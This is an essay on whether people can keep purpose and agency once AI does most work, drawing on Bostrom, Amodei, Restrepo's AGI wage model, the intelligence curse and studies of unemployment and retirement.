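People still care who the best human chess player is. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 6* (2026) describes the sixth game of the world title match, in which Javokhir Sindarov increased his lead over Gukesh. Sindarov chose a risky opening to surprise Gukesh and gave up a rook for a less valuable piece on move 13. His attack put Gukesh under pressure on the board and on the clock, and Gukesh blundered on move 23 and lost two moves later. A good chess program would have avoided the blunder, but the game would have been duller.

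Burke thinks professional chess has largely become the art of imitating a machine, since top players have to study computer moves closely. This is a loss for anyone who loved finding new ideas at the board. But Sindarov was trying to unsettle a particular opponent who was short of time, and a player cannot fully learn how to do that from a computer's list of best moves.

The best players may mind losing to AI more than amateurs do, because amateurs already lose to other people and never thought they were extending the limits of the game. Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to AlphaGo, gave up professional play and told The New York Times in 2024 that losing to AI had, in a sense, meant the collapse of his entire world.

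Chess provides good evidence for artificial purpose, but for little else. Other people never depended on the games, so when machines became stronger players, they did not take over anything that others had needed. Most of today's players also have jobs, studies or families, and chess is a small part of their lives, so their experience does not show how they would feel if games were most of what they had.

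### Whether chosen obstacles are make-believe

Bostrom concedes that artificial purposes are "fake purposes in some sense", because people invent them while the world is full of things that need doing. Suits raises a similar worry at the end of his book, where his Grasshopper foresees that some utopians would decide that a life of games was not worth living and would convince themselves that houses built by people were better than houses built by computers.

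Golfers really do get the ball in the hole, with skill that took years to acquire, so they are not pretending. A doctor whose patients had switched to an AI would be pretending if she spent her days treating actors while everyone talked as if lives were at stake. She might do better to take up an activity that was never useful. A chosen aim can also come to matter to others, as it does for a footballer whose whole country wants to win the World Cup. Her winning goal would make millions of people happy, even though it is needed only because people invented football.

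This reply works for purposes that people share, but a life also needs some continuity. In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, summarises what he calls Fun Theory, a set of conditions for a future in which people would want to live. He thinks technology should remove drudgery to make room for better challenges, and that people need a steady supply of novelty that teaches them something. He also objects to a life divided into episodes without lasting consequences, such as playing "one really great video game after another", which he writes does not make a life story.

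His conditions cover all three kinds of agency. He thinks people should plan and navigate their own futures, under stable rules that are the same for everyone, instead of having a higher power arrange their lives. He thinks they should do things with their own brains and bodies, or with tools they understand. He also notes that people's ancestors, who lived in bands of about 50, had some real control over their band's politics, whereas citizens of a modern state hardly ever have such control over theirs.

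Yudkowsky also thinks that most people dislike being overshadowed, so human minds should not have to compete with vastly superior ones in the same areas. Either the machines must stay out of those areas, or people's emotions must change so that they don't mind being unnecessary. He prefers changing the environment because he considers changing minds far riskier.

One of his laws is that offering people a way round a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even if they refuse it. If that were always true, it would undermine artificial purpose. Chess is a counterexample, since almost every player owns a phone that could find a better move, and a close game is still tense. The law is more plausible where danger is part of the point, as in climbing, because a climber who could call for rescue at any moment would not face the same risk of death.

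Bostrom mentions in passing that utopians could have zones where the technology does not work, and Astral Codex Ten's reviewer liked this idea more than anything else in the book. In such a zone, a climber who fell into a crevasse would die. The reviewer asks what should happen if she then changed her mind and begged for help. Rescuing her would make the danger fake for everybody else, but the alternative is to let someone die to protect other people's sense of adventure.

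The same reviewer doubts that sport would survive a complete understanding of the human body. If a computer could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she would lift next year, competitions would go to whoever missed the fewest sessions. And if people could buy better bodies, the richest would win. Team games and chess are harder to predict, because much depends on what opponents do to each other. Prediction would also spoil practice less than contests, because a woman who wants to lift her own weight would still have to train, even if she knew the date she would succeed.

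Players would, however, have to keep AI out. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes watching a friend prompt Anthropic's model Claude to optimise a "speedrun" of Pokémon Blue, an attempt to finish the video game as fast as possible. The friend had never run the game before, and after a couple of days he had a world record in a category that already permitted software tools. If players want records to measure human skill, they have to agree on rules and enforce them, so even games depend on players having some say over their own small institutions.

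### Whether people need to be the best, or to be needed

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that it is very likely a mistake to think a task is meaningless because an AI could do it better. Most people are not the best in the world at anything, and it does not seem to bother them. He may spend a day trying to ride a bicycle up a mountain faster, and does not care that someone else is much better at it. He thinks that meaning comes mostly from human relationships, and that people who want accomplishment could spend years on a difficult project, as they do now when they try to found a company or become a Hollywood actor.

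Amodei's observation about rank is correct, but people who rank low can still be needed. The five-hundredth best surgeon in a country still saves lives, because the 499 better surgeons cannot treat everyone. Amodei acknowledges that people today can contribute through comparative advantage, which means doing whatever they are relatively good at even if others could do everything better. He also expects AI eventually to become so cheap and effective that this no longer helps. That change would not affect the mountain bicycle ride, but a company would not be quite the same project if its founder knew that no customer would be worse off without it.

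Amodei also points out that hunter-gatherers might have thought life would be meaningless without hunting and its rituals, and might not have understood what people in a mechanised society could usefully do. They would have been wrong, which is a good reason to doubt anyone who is confident that the next change will make life meaningless. But the people who gave up hunting found new ways to be useful to one another, such as growing food, nursing the sick and building roads, so their example is not evidence of how people would fare without any way to be useful.

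In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls finding purpose a matter of attitude and says that society needs to break the link between people's economic value and their self-worth. He is more worried about personal control. He warns that AI systems might watch people's every move and tell them exactly what to do and say, giving them a life that is good in some sense but lacks freedom or pride in what they have done. Zhou sees something similar in Amodei's own vision, which he reads as one where loving but paternalistic machines do everything essential and humans enjoy the benefits. Amodei could answer that people would still choose their own friends and projects. That would address personal control but leave open how much say people would have over the machines.

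In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, David Chapman (2026) imagines that superintelligent AI brings about a "eucatastrophe", a sudden turn of events that averts disaster. He thinks people misunderstand meaning when they worry that life would lose it if AI satisfied every desire and left nothing to look forward to. Hope was never a good source of meaning, he argues, because people who live for an imagined future overlook what is in front of them. He says that meaning exists only in the present, which AI would not take away.

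He also argues that work is meaningful only for a minority. Many others enjoy the company at work but find the work tedious, and an improved version of village life might seem like heaven to them. Particular meanings fade all the time and new ones replace them, so he does not expect people to lose much meaning overall.

Chapman is persuasive about people who put off living until some future date, but people can care about the future without avoiding the present. A doctor setting a child's broken arm may be completely absorbed in the work, partly because the child will be able to use the arm. If the child would have been fine without her, the work would mean something different to her. Chapman's claim about new meanings also faces Scripter's accessibility problem, since something may well become meaningful to the doctor in time, but she cannot count on it. Chapman's village is a more practical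 suggestion, because village life gives people neighbours who want their company.

### Whether good experience is enough

A hedonist would say that the search for substitutes is mistaken, because people value agency for how it feels: using it usually feels good and losing it usually feels terrible. If a life without efficacy felt wonderful throughout, it would lack nothing. On this view, the doctor's grief and boredom are bad for her, but she suffers no further loss. Hedonists can also explain why agency seems to matter apart from how it feels. For most of history, people who did not care whether their efforts succeeded went hungry, so humans are strongly attached to being effective and might remain so even after it stopped being useful.

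Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known objection. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. She would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain and think it was all really happening. Nozick expected most people to refuse, for three reasons: they want to do certain things and not just feel as if they were, they want to be a certain sort of person, and they want contact with a reality that humans have not made up. The first reason is close to a demand for efficacy.

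Later experiments suggest that people refuse the machine partly because they tend to prefer whatever life they are used to, as the philosopher Felipe De Brigard concluded in 2010. He reversed the question, asking students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and to choose between staying and returning to their real lives. When he told them that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87% chose to stay. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% did. When he told them they were rich artists in Monaco, half did. If people cared about reality above all, far more of them should have wanted to leave.

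In 2014, the philosopher Dan Weijers tried to remove this attachment to the status quo by asking people about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half outside it. A small majority said the machine would be best for him from then on, whereas a large majority of those given a version of Nozick's original offer had refused it for themselves.

These results weaken Nozick's argument but do not reverse it. If habit alone explained people's choices, nearly everyone in De Brigard's study would have chosen to stay in the machine, because it was the life they knew. About half wanted to leave, including many who did not know what they would find outside. Some attachment to a familiar life is also reasonable, since it includes a person's friends.

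The experience machine is an imperfect test of life under abundance because it takes away several things at once. The person in the tank has no real friends, knows nothing about her situation and achieves nothing outside her own head. Under abundance, the doctor would lose only the efficacy she had in medicine. A closer test would offer her a choice between a pleasant retirement among real people and a simulated hospital where she believed she was saving lives. Someone who chose the retirement would be valuing truth over the feeling of being useful. That choice would count against hedonism, but it would also suggest that a life can be worth choosing without efficacy.

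Bostrom suggests that critics of pleasure might change their minds if they tried it. But an experience strong enough to win over every critic may do so by changing what they care about. If the gods made Sisyphus love rolling his stone, for example, he would recommend it to anyone. The critics' approval afterwards is therefore weak evidence that they were wrong before, though refusing to try the experience doesn't show that they were right.

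Hedonism would also weaken the case for personal control. A hedonist today has good reason to let people run their own lives, because they generally know best what they enjoy. If an AI knew better, she would lose that reason and would not object to a machine making everyone's choices, as long as people felt free. Someone who finds this alarming thinks that something besides experience matters.

Bostrom makes a weaker claim, that lives in deep utopia might have less meaning but be so rich in other ways that people would gain on balance. Hammerton objects in his review that Bostrom suggests rich experience might compensate for lost meaning without explaining how to weigh one against the other. If the doctor is happier than before but has lost something she cared about, Bostrom gives us no way to tell whether she is better off overall.

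Bostrom also develops his reply to Metz, that loving and appreciating the good may be enough, into his own theory of meaning. Hammerton considers the theory a plausible contender but objects that Bostrom never systematically defends it against rivals such as Metz's. So the book shows that meaning could survive deep redundancy if one theory is right, but it gives readers who hold a stricter theory little reason to abandon it. Bostrom has some excuse, since he told Clearer Thinking that he meant the book to prepare people to think about the question rather than to argue for a thesis. He added that ending the world's present miseries might be reason enough to want utopia, even without counting its pleasures.

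People differ in how much they need a purpose. A reviewer on GreaterWrong thinks that Bostrom passes too quickly over the Eastern traditions that discourage attachment to purpose, and that people who lived for millions of years would probably come to feel differently about purpose. Bostrom describes a solved world in which human nature is fully malleable, so technology could quickly remove the doctor's wish to be needed. She would then be content, but she would have to decide while she still had the wish, and she might see the treatment as a cure or as another loss.

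## The view that agency depends on economic and political power

Bostrom leaves aside the question of who would govern a solved world. Other writers start with it because they think people's control over their own lives and influence on their society depend largely on somebody needing their work. A hospital that needs nurses has to pay them enough to stay, and a government that depends on taxes has a reason to keep its taxpayers healthy and educated. If machines did all the work, people might be well fed but unable to bargain, improve their position or change their society. The doctor could spend her state income on golf and choir practice, but if the state cut that income, she would have nothing to withhold in response.

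### What human work would be worth

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models what would happen to wages if somebody developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with computers and the machines they control. He assumes that the world's computing power keeps growing without limit. But the amount available at any given moment is limited, so using it for one job means not using it for another.

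In the model, people and computers can both do a given type of work, and the amount they get done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power spent on the work, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human labour. Today α is infinite for many kinds of work, because no amount of computing power would do the job. AGI makes α finite everywhere, though for some work it may still be very large.

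Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. An economy needs more bottleneck work to keep growing. If the amount stayed fixed while everything else expanded, its price would rise without limit. Possible examples are producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed without holding up growth or becoming enormously expensive. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and customer support as examples, and thinks academic economics may be another.

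Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work. Suppose computers ran the farms and power stations while only people did science. Computing power would keep growing but the number of scientists would not, so a shortage of scientists would hold back the whole economy and drive up their pay. At some point a scientist would cost more than the computing power needed to replace one, and laboratories would start using computers, though people might still do science too.

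Restrepo argues that comparative advantage, which Amodei also mentions, does not necessarily imply that people and computers should divide the work between them, because the principle does not require both sides to specialise. When two partners trade two goods and one partner is vastly larger, the larger one makes both goods itself, and its costs set their prices.

Once computers can do all the bottleneck work, a worker is worth the computing power that she frees for other uses. If it would take ten units to replace her, employing her is like having ten more units. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output is therefore a sum:

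Y = A × (Q + CEU × H)

Here Q is all the computing power in the economy, H is the number of workers, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. CEU stands for "compute-equivalent units", the computing power needed to replace one worker at the task where she is hardest to replace. Each worker earns A × CEU.

Suppose there are 100 workers, replacing any one of them would take 10 units of computing power, and each unit of computing power produces one unit of output a year.

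| Computing power | Total output | Wage per worker | Labour's share of output | Fall in output if half the workers stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 50% | 25% |
| 9,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 99,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.5% |

Output grows fiftyfold while the workers' wages stay the same. They are no poorer, but a strike that would once have been a disaster is now hardly noticeable.

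The results are very different in an economy where workers and machines multiply each other's output. If output were the square root of the product of the number of machines and the number of workers, for example, a strike by half the workers would cut output by 29% however many machines there were, and quadrupling the number of machines would double wages.

Supplementary work does not solve the problem. People might keep all the jobs in hotels and theatres, but only as long as their wages stay below the cost of the computing power that could replace them.

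Restrepo proves that if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages will be at least as high as they were before AGI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least that much outside it. The proof fails if the zone also needs land or energy, because it would have to compete for them with the AGI economy. Restrepo thinks losses would still be limited, since AGI would help expand the supply of both. Some workers could also lose a lot even if total wages did not fall. For example, if computers suddenly learned the last task that only surgeons could do, surgeons' pay would drop at once.

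Restrepo ends by remarking that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas "in the AGI world, we would not be missed". His point is about purpose, and it is close to the loss of efficacy that Danaher describes. But workers who would not be missed would also lose bargaining power, because they could gain little by going on strike.

### Laine on capital and ambition

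Rudolf Laine describes what this would mean for people who start with nothing. He first made the argument in his own essay, and a version of it became a chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*, a book-length series by Drago and Laine (2025).

Even very rich people now find it hard to turn money into achievements. They have to find talented people, judge them correctly and persuade them to work on somebody else's project, and the best often have projects of their own. An AI that had proved its talent for research could be copied for anyone who could pay. Capital, by which Laine means money and things like factories and data centres, would therefore buy results more reliably, and people's labour would give them less leverage, than ever before.

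This would close most of the routes by which outsiders now rise. A founder with no money can succeed today because investors need founders. With AI, investors could launch hundreds of companies without any. Scientists and writers would compete with machines that did their work better. Laine expects politics to remain the most open route, since voters will probably want human representatives and politicians make the rules about who may do the job.

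He also does not expect governments to equalise people's starting positions. He cites historical research which found that large falls in inequality have followed wars, revolutions, pandemics and state collapse, and hardly ever deliberate political choices. So whoever owned capital when AI replaced labour would keep the advantage. In Drago and Laine's best case, the world would resemble a richer, more unequal Norway, where everyone lived well but nobody could rise by working. A person's importance might instead come from family ties, such as having an uncle who had been on the technical staff at OpenAI.

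Laine worries more about a static society than about inequality. Most people never found a company or overturn a scientific theory, but they benefit when others can, because a firm or party that could be displaced has to serve people well to keep its position.

The ranking among owners is less certain to stay fixed, because some heirs waste fortunes and some investors back the wrong companies. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect most wealth to end up with the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors, so some owners would overtake others. But none of them would move up by being useful, and people who started with nothing to invest could not compete.

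### Why states look after their people

Drago and Laine extend the argument from careers to the state. They say that states and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that taxes wages gains from building schools. If its revenue came from AI companies, it would have no financial reason to build them. Drago and Laine use this to answer the claim that parents' desire for a human in the classroom will always keep teachers employed, since somebody still has to pay for the school.

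They call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, yet almost three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

But resource wealth doesn't always have this effect. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. If the source of a government's money determined how it treated its people, the two countries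 should have ended up much more alike.

Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. This weakens the purely economic version of the argument but supports the broader claim that rulers look after people who have some power over them. Drago and Laine do not expect this threat to last once AI is advanced, because surveillance could find rebels early and autonomous drones could defeat them. They also point out that a ruler who gives in to a threat can return to repression later.

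Norway escaped the curse without such a threat. It had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. Another study that Drago and Laine cite found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. For rich democracies, this is the most encouraging evidence in the book. It shows that good institutions can survive a large unearned income. But Norway still needed its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, so its example doesn't show that such institutions can survive when people are no longer needed for anything.

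The book recommends preventing AI disasters, because they would give governments an excuse to centralise power. It also recommends strengthening democratic institutions and spreading AI widely so that it adds to what ordinary people can do. Restrepo's model suggests that spreading AI would help only up to a point. An AI that makes a nurse twice as productive increases her bargaining power only as long as the hospital still needs a nurse. After that, her power would have to come from owning some of the AI or having a say in how it was used.

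*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about the economy, culture and the state together. According to the paper, people keep these systems roughly in line with what they want in two ways. They influence them explicitly, for example by voting, striking and boycotting companies, and implicitly, because the systems can't work without people. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse to shoot. Shops sell coffee to ordinary people because ordinary people have money, which they have mainly because they do useful work. The paper suggests that the implicit influence may matter more, and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

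People could lose this influence without any AI system rebelling. A company hands decisions to AI because its competitors do, and a government does the same because it fears falling behind other countries. Each system might do exactly what its owner asked while people as a whole lost control of the result. The losses would also reinforce one another, since companies that grew rich by replacing workers could spend some of the money persuading voters and politicians to let them continue.

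Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than today but can no longer steer society, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy. Only relative disempowerment is compatible with abundance. Under it, elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones, and voters could not follow the reasoning well enough to object. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which are producing more elaborate art and reaching more people than ever but have little influence over the states around them. In an abundant society, relative disempowerment could become absolute because people would have no means of stopping it.

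In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that people would fight back. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out conflict, protest and changes of heart, all of which are common in history. In his view, people's responses will depend on what they think AI is doing to them as well as on what it actually does, just as a rumour can bring down a solvent bank. He thinks the most serious disruption may come from people anticipating advanced AI, before the technology arrives.

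Jedlička's objection is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and resist, but they wrote much more about the pressures against resistance than about resistance itself. But protest works best while workers can strike and soldiers can disobey, so if Jedlička is right that people will react early, they will still have that leverage.

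### Why efficient markets would not secure autonomy

Another hope is that markets would protect people, since nobody has to buy what they don't want. The best-known theoretical support for markets is the first welfare theorem. According to the theorem, competitive trading under certain conditions leads to a Pareto-efficient result, in which nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, examines what happens to the theorem when AI systems take part in the market.

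The theorem treats preferences as exogenous, meaning that the market does not change what people want. Suppose instead that a company uses AI to shape its customers' attention and beliefs until they want what it sells. The customers pay a fair price and get what they now want, but Perrier argues that satisfying a desire someone else induced is worth less to a person than satisfying one she formed herself. Perrier calls this effect an "autonomy externality" because the price leaves it out, just as the price of steel may leave out the harm from smoke.

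The theorem also assumes that the person who chooses is the person whose welfare is at stake. That assumption fails when someone lets an AI do her shopping and the AI has learned her tastes imperfectly. If the doctor can afford either a holiday, worth 10 to her, or a new kitchen, worth 6, and her AI scores the holiday at 7 and the kitchen at 8, it buys the kitchen and she loses 4. Perrier shows that, in well-behaved cases, the loss is at most twice the largest gap between the AI's scores and the person's own values. The largest gap here is 3, for the holiday, so she could not have lost more than 6.

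In both cases, the theorem no longer guarantees an efficient result, even if supply matches demand and every seller competes honestly, though the result may still be efficient. Perrier also proves a revised theorem, in which markets are efficient if prices, assigned rights or regulation cover everything that matters to people's autonomy, including manipulation and the mistakes of AI agents. Perrier answers the objection that economists have long known about manipulation and careless agents by arguing that AI will make such problems far more common.

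Even a market that satisfied the revised theorem might leave people with little autonomy. The theorem holds legally assigned and protected rights fixed when it compares outcomes, so an economy in which people had hardly any rights could satisfy it. The efficiency test also leaves out who owns what. If one company owned all the computing power and shared none of the proceeds, the result could still be Pareto efficient, because sharing would make its owners worse off. Somebody would have to establish people's rights and incomes before the market opened, which again raises the question of whether people would have the political power to insist on it.

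### Whether enough for everyone is enough

Many people reply that none of this matters much if everyone's material wants are met. Laine accepts that a sufficiently productive economy could end poverty, and that a little generosity from its richest owners might be enough. In the example above, giving each of the 100 workers an income of 10 without requiring any work would cost half of total output in the first row of the table but only 1% in the last. Supporting people therefore takes a much smaller share of output as they become less able to demand support.

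This is a good answer to the fear of going hungry but a weaker one to the fear of dependence. An income that somebody else can stop gives its recipient less control over her life, as financially dependent spouses know and many citizens of the Gulf states might recognise. It also would not give people a say in shared decisions, because a kind owner could supply everybody with food, houses and medicine for centuries without consulting them.

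Some wants would also stay unmet because positional goods, such as the biggest yacht in Bostrom's example, would remain scarce. Machines can build any number of cottages, but they cannot fit them all on the shore of the same quiet lake. When everyone gets richer, everyone can bid more for the lakeside cottages, so the same people get them at a higher price.

A person's access to positional goods depends on her income relative to other people's. Suppose a lakeside cottage costs one year's wages in the first row of the table, and its price rises in line with total output. By the last row it costs fifty years' wages, although the worker earns as much as before and can buy just as much food. She has lost nothing if she only wants to be comfortable, but she is much worse off if she wants to live by that lake or to have influence in a town where others can outspend her fifty times over.

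Scarcity might help workers too, if people want something only a human can supply. The economist Alex Imas argues that abundance will change what is scarce without ending scarcity. In Imas and Trammell's interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), one candidate for what will stay scarce is the "relational sector", where customers pay partly for a person's involvement. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas gives the example of Starbucks, which has been reversing some of its automation and hiring more baristas per shop after finding that handwritten notes on cups and comfortable seats led customers to stay longer.

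Experiments also support this. According to a summary of *What Will Be Scarce?*, Imas and a co-author found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that some other people, chosen at random, could not have it. In another study, exclusivity raised the value of art by 44% when a human had made it and by 21% when an AI had.

Restrepo's conclusion about wages depends on his assumption that enough computing power could make up for any lack of a human touch. He asks whether someone would insist on a human therapist if she could have the combined skill of the best therapists in the world at any hour. If some people would insist regardless, no amount of computing power could replace human therapists, and Restrepo's cap on wages would not apply to them. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* accepts that robots would remove the main reason labour has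 kept a large share of income, but asks whether labour might keep that share because people still want some things made by humans. If so, it suggests, the way to prepare may be to learn a skill such as playing the banjo instead of buying shares in Nvidia.

The evidence so far comes from customers who mostly live on wages and grew up with human baristas, so it is a poor guide to what the owners of vast fortunes will want to buy. A banjo player whose income depends on the taste of a few rich listeners has some bargaining power, but much less than a nurse whose hospital would have to close without her and her colleagues.

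### Sharing the income or the machines

Restrepo mentions that governments could distribute the gains from AI by paying everyone a universal income, or by treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. A worker with an equal share of these returns would see her income grow with the economy even if her wages did not. In the last row of the table, her share would add 990 a year to her wage of 10.

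Trammell and Patel doubt that wider share ownership will happen by itself, because more and more of the best investments are closed to the public. At the end of 2025 they noted that the sultan of Oman could invest directly in the AI company xAI, while an American could not do so through an ordinary workplace pension. Poor countries catch up mainly by importing capital and know-how that make their workers more productive, and full automation would end this too. Unless the rich become far more generous, Trammell and Patel think a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

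Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution can create a new dependence. Taxpayers have some power over a government that needs their money. If the government instead hands out the income from AI, people lose that power and the government gains power over them. This loss is real, but its size depends on how the money reaches people. A monthly payment that officials can stop gives those officials great power. A share in the machines that its owner can keep, sell or leave to her children gives officials less power, though she still needs courts that will defend her claim. If the shares also came with votes on what the machines should be used for, people would have some shared say in that too. A right to move to another country or community would further limit any one provider's power.

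*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that politics can be trusted because people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and because the money automation earns has to go somewhere. This is legally correct, since automation does not take away anyone's vote. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that governments respect elections partly because they cannot function without the people who vote in them. The disagreement is over how well democratic habits would last once governments no longer needed those people. The experience of the oil states suggests that it matters whether such habits were established before the oil wealth arrived.

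If agency depends on economic and political power, the timing of any reform matters. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. A later generation might want the same law just as much but have less power to get it.

### A slow transition, and the leverage people have now

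Full substitution may take a long time. Séb Krier, who writes on AI policy, has sketched a future in which it happens slowly and work becomes optional. Restrepo's model also allows for slow substitution. If computing power is what limits automation, computers take over tasks gradually and total wages rise along the way. He suggests that much of today's work might never be automated, because the computing power would be better used for fusion energy or for protecting the Earth from asteroids.

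If work were optional, people would have more power than they have now, as long as employers still wanted to hire them. A cleaner who could live without her wages could refuse to work for a bad manager, who would then have to offer her better terms. For a while, people might have both an independent income and labour that employers wanted, and that would be the best time to secure broad ownership and strong rights. This period might be shorter than it looked, because Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in human skills as soon as they foresee automation, which would weaken workers before machines could replace them.

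Many people already have little economic or political power to lose. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) points out that free elections already exist alongside great inequalities of wealth and influence, and concludes that voters should not expect democracy to restrain the companies behind AI. A warehouse worker whose employer could replace her within days might see little difference between depending on that employer and depending on the state. A guaranteed income could even give her more control over her life.

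But workers have most of their leverage as a group. The company could quickly replace one of them but not all of them, which is why strikes have won shorter hours and higher pay for people who could not have bargained alone. The economy Restrepo describes would take away this collective power, and a low-paid worker probably depends on it more than the doctor does.

Retired people are a better counterexample to the view that agency depends on being needed. Most no longer produce anything employers want, yet in many democracies governments are afraid to cut their pensions. They have votes, savings, and the sympathy of younger workers who expect to be old one day. If nobody worked, everyone would rely on the same kind of payment, so the voters defending it might be more united than pensioners have been. But they would have only their votes and whatever they owned to defend it with, because no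 workers would be left to strike on their behalf.

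## How people fare today when they do not work or need not work

Several groups of people already live without a job or could do so. They include pensioners, people who have lost their jobs, lottery winners, people whose spouses earn enough for two, and citizens of the Gulf states, where most working citizens long had secure government jobs. Chan and colleagues, four researchers at Google DeepMind, reviewed how such people fare to learn how AI might affect everyone else. They conclude that people can live well without ordinary paid work, though many do not. They think this depends on whether people chose their situation, whether other activities give them what a job would, and how their society regards people who do not work.

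Most Americans said in the poll that people need jobs for purpose and dignity, but this is a belief, and many of them have never lived without work. In large American surveys, over 90% of retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. The people polled could still be right, because someone may be satisfied with a life that has lost some of its purpose. Researchers therefore distinguish life satisfaction, a person's judgement of her life as a whole, from her mood during the day and her sense of purpose. They know far more about satisfaction and health than about purpose.

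### What a job provides besides pay

People take jobs to earn money, but in 1981 the social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that jobs also provide five things people may not have been looking for: a structure to the day, contact with other people, status and an identity, regular activity, and a part in some purpose larger than their own. She called these latent benefits and thought unemployed people suffer mainly from losing them. David Fryer replied in 1986 that they suffer mainly from losing their income. Someone worried about next month's rent cannot plan to take a course or move to another city, and Fryer thought this loss of freedom caused most of the harm.

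If Fryer is right that unemployment is chiefly a loss of personal control, abundance would prevent most of that loss for as long as people could rely on their incomes. Jahoda's account is less reassuring, because a monthly payment provides none of the five benefits she attributes to work. Of those benefits, only shared purpose is close to efficacy, and people can get even that from belonging to an organisation to which they contribute very little.

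An Australian study that Chan and colleagues cite compared the two accounts by questioning unemployed people. Financial strain was the best predictor of how they felt. Status, time structure and shared purpose also predicted it, but social contact and regular activity did not. The researchers questioned people only once, so they could not rule out that unhappy people found it harder to manage their money and organise their days. The result on social contact fits European surveys, in which unemployed people often see as much of their friends and family as anyone else. But they drop out of clubs and go on fewer expensive outings, apparently because they cannot afford them.

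### When a workplace closes

Comparing people who have jobs with people who don't can mislead, because some people may have lost their jobs because they were ill. Studies of plant closures largely avoid this problem, since healthy workers lose their jobs along with sick ones. *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation* (Browning and Heinesen, 2011) followed 33,070 Danish men whose workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002. The men were aged 20 to 60, worked full-time and had a steady record of employment. The study compared them with workers from workplaces that stayed open, weighted to match the men on age, education, earnings, past illnesses and many other characteristics.

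| Period | Risk of death, men who lost their jobs | Risk of death, comparison group | Increase in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the closure | 0.36% | 0.20% | 84% |
| First 4 years | 1.37% | 1.01% | 36% |
| First 10 years | 4.02% | 3.42% | 17% |
| First 20 years | 11.67% | 10.56% | 10% |

Chan and colleagues use the version published in 2012, in which the risk was 79% higher in the year of the closure and 11% higher over 20 years. The long-run figures include the early years, when the risk was greater. In years 16 to 20, a man's annual risk was only about 7% higher.

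In the year of the closure, 120 of the men died, about 55 more than if they had died at the same rate as the comparison group. Deaths from circulatory disease more than doubled that year and suicides more than quadrupled, though there were only 15 suicides. Cancer deaths did not rise significantly. This makes sense if stress caused the extra deaths, because cancer usually takes years to develop.

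In the closures, these men lost their income, their daily company, their usefulness and any choice about whether to stop working, all at once. We therefore cannot tell from the deaths whether Jahoda or Fryer was right. Denmark has a generous welfare state, which suggests that money was not the whole explanation, but money clearly matters. In another study that Chan and colleagues cite, plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets. Within the United States, unemployment had less effect on suicide in states with more generous benefits.

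The harm to life satisfaction also tends to grow the longer people are out of work. A German study found that it lasted at least five years after people found another job, but an American study using the same methods had found no lasting effect. Although unemployed people tend to be less satisfied with their lives, some research finds that they feel about as good during the day as employed people do, because they have more leisure and many people don't enjoy working.

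### Whether choice explains the difference

Retired people do not work either, but they usually fare much better. The psychologist Mo Wang followed people through retirement and found that the wellbeing of about 70% hardly changed. For another 25% or so it fell at first and then recovered, and for about 5%, many of whom had left stressful jobs, it improved. He found no group whose wellbeing fell and stayed low. However, his data covered only people who lived for at least eight years or so after retiring, so they may leave out some who fared worst.

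Chan and colleagues think choice is a large part of the explanation. Unemployment is involuntary by definition, whereas most people choose to retire. In a separate study, between 20% and 30% of workers said that illness, a layoff or the need to care for someone had forced them to retire. The experience of such people is closer to that of the unemployed. Across several countries, they report worse physical and mental health than voluntary retirees, even after researchers adjust for earlier health, income and type of job.

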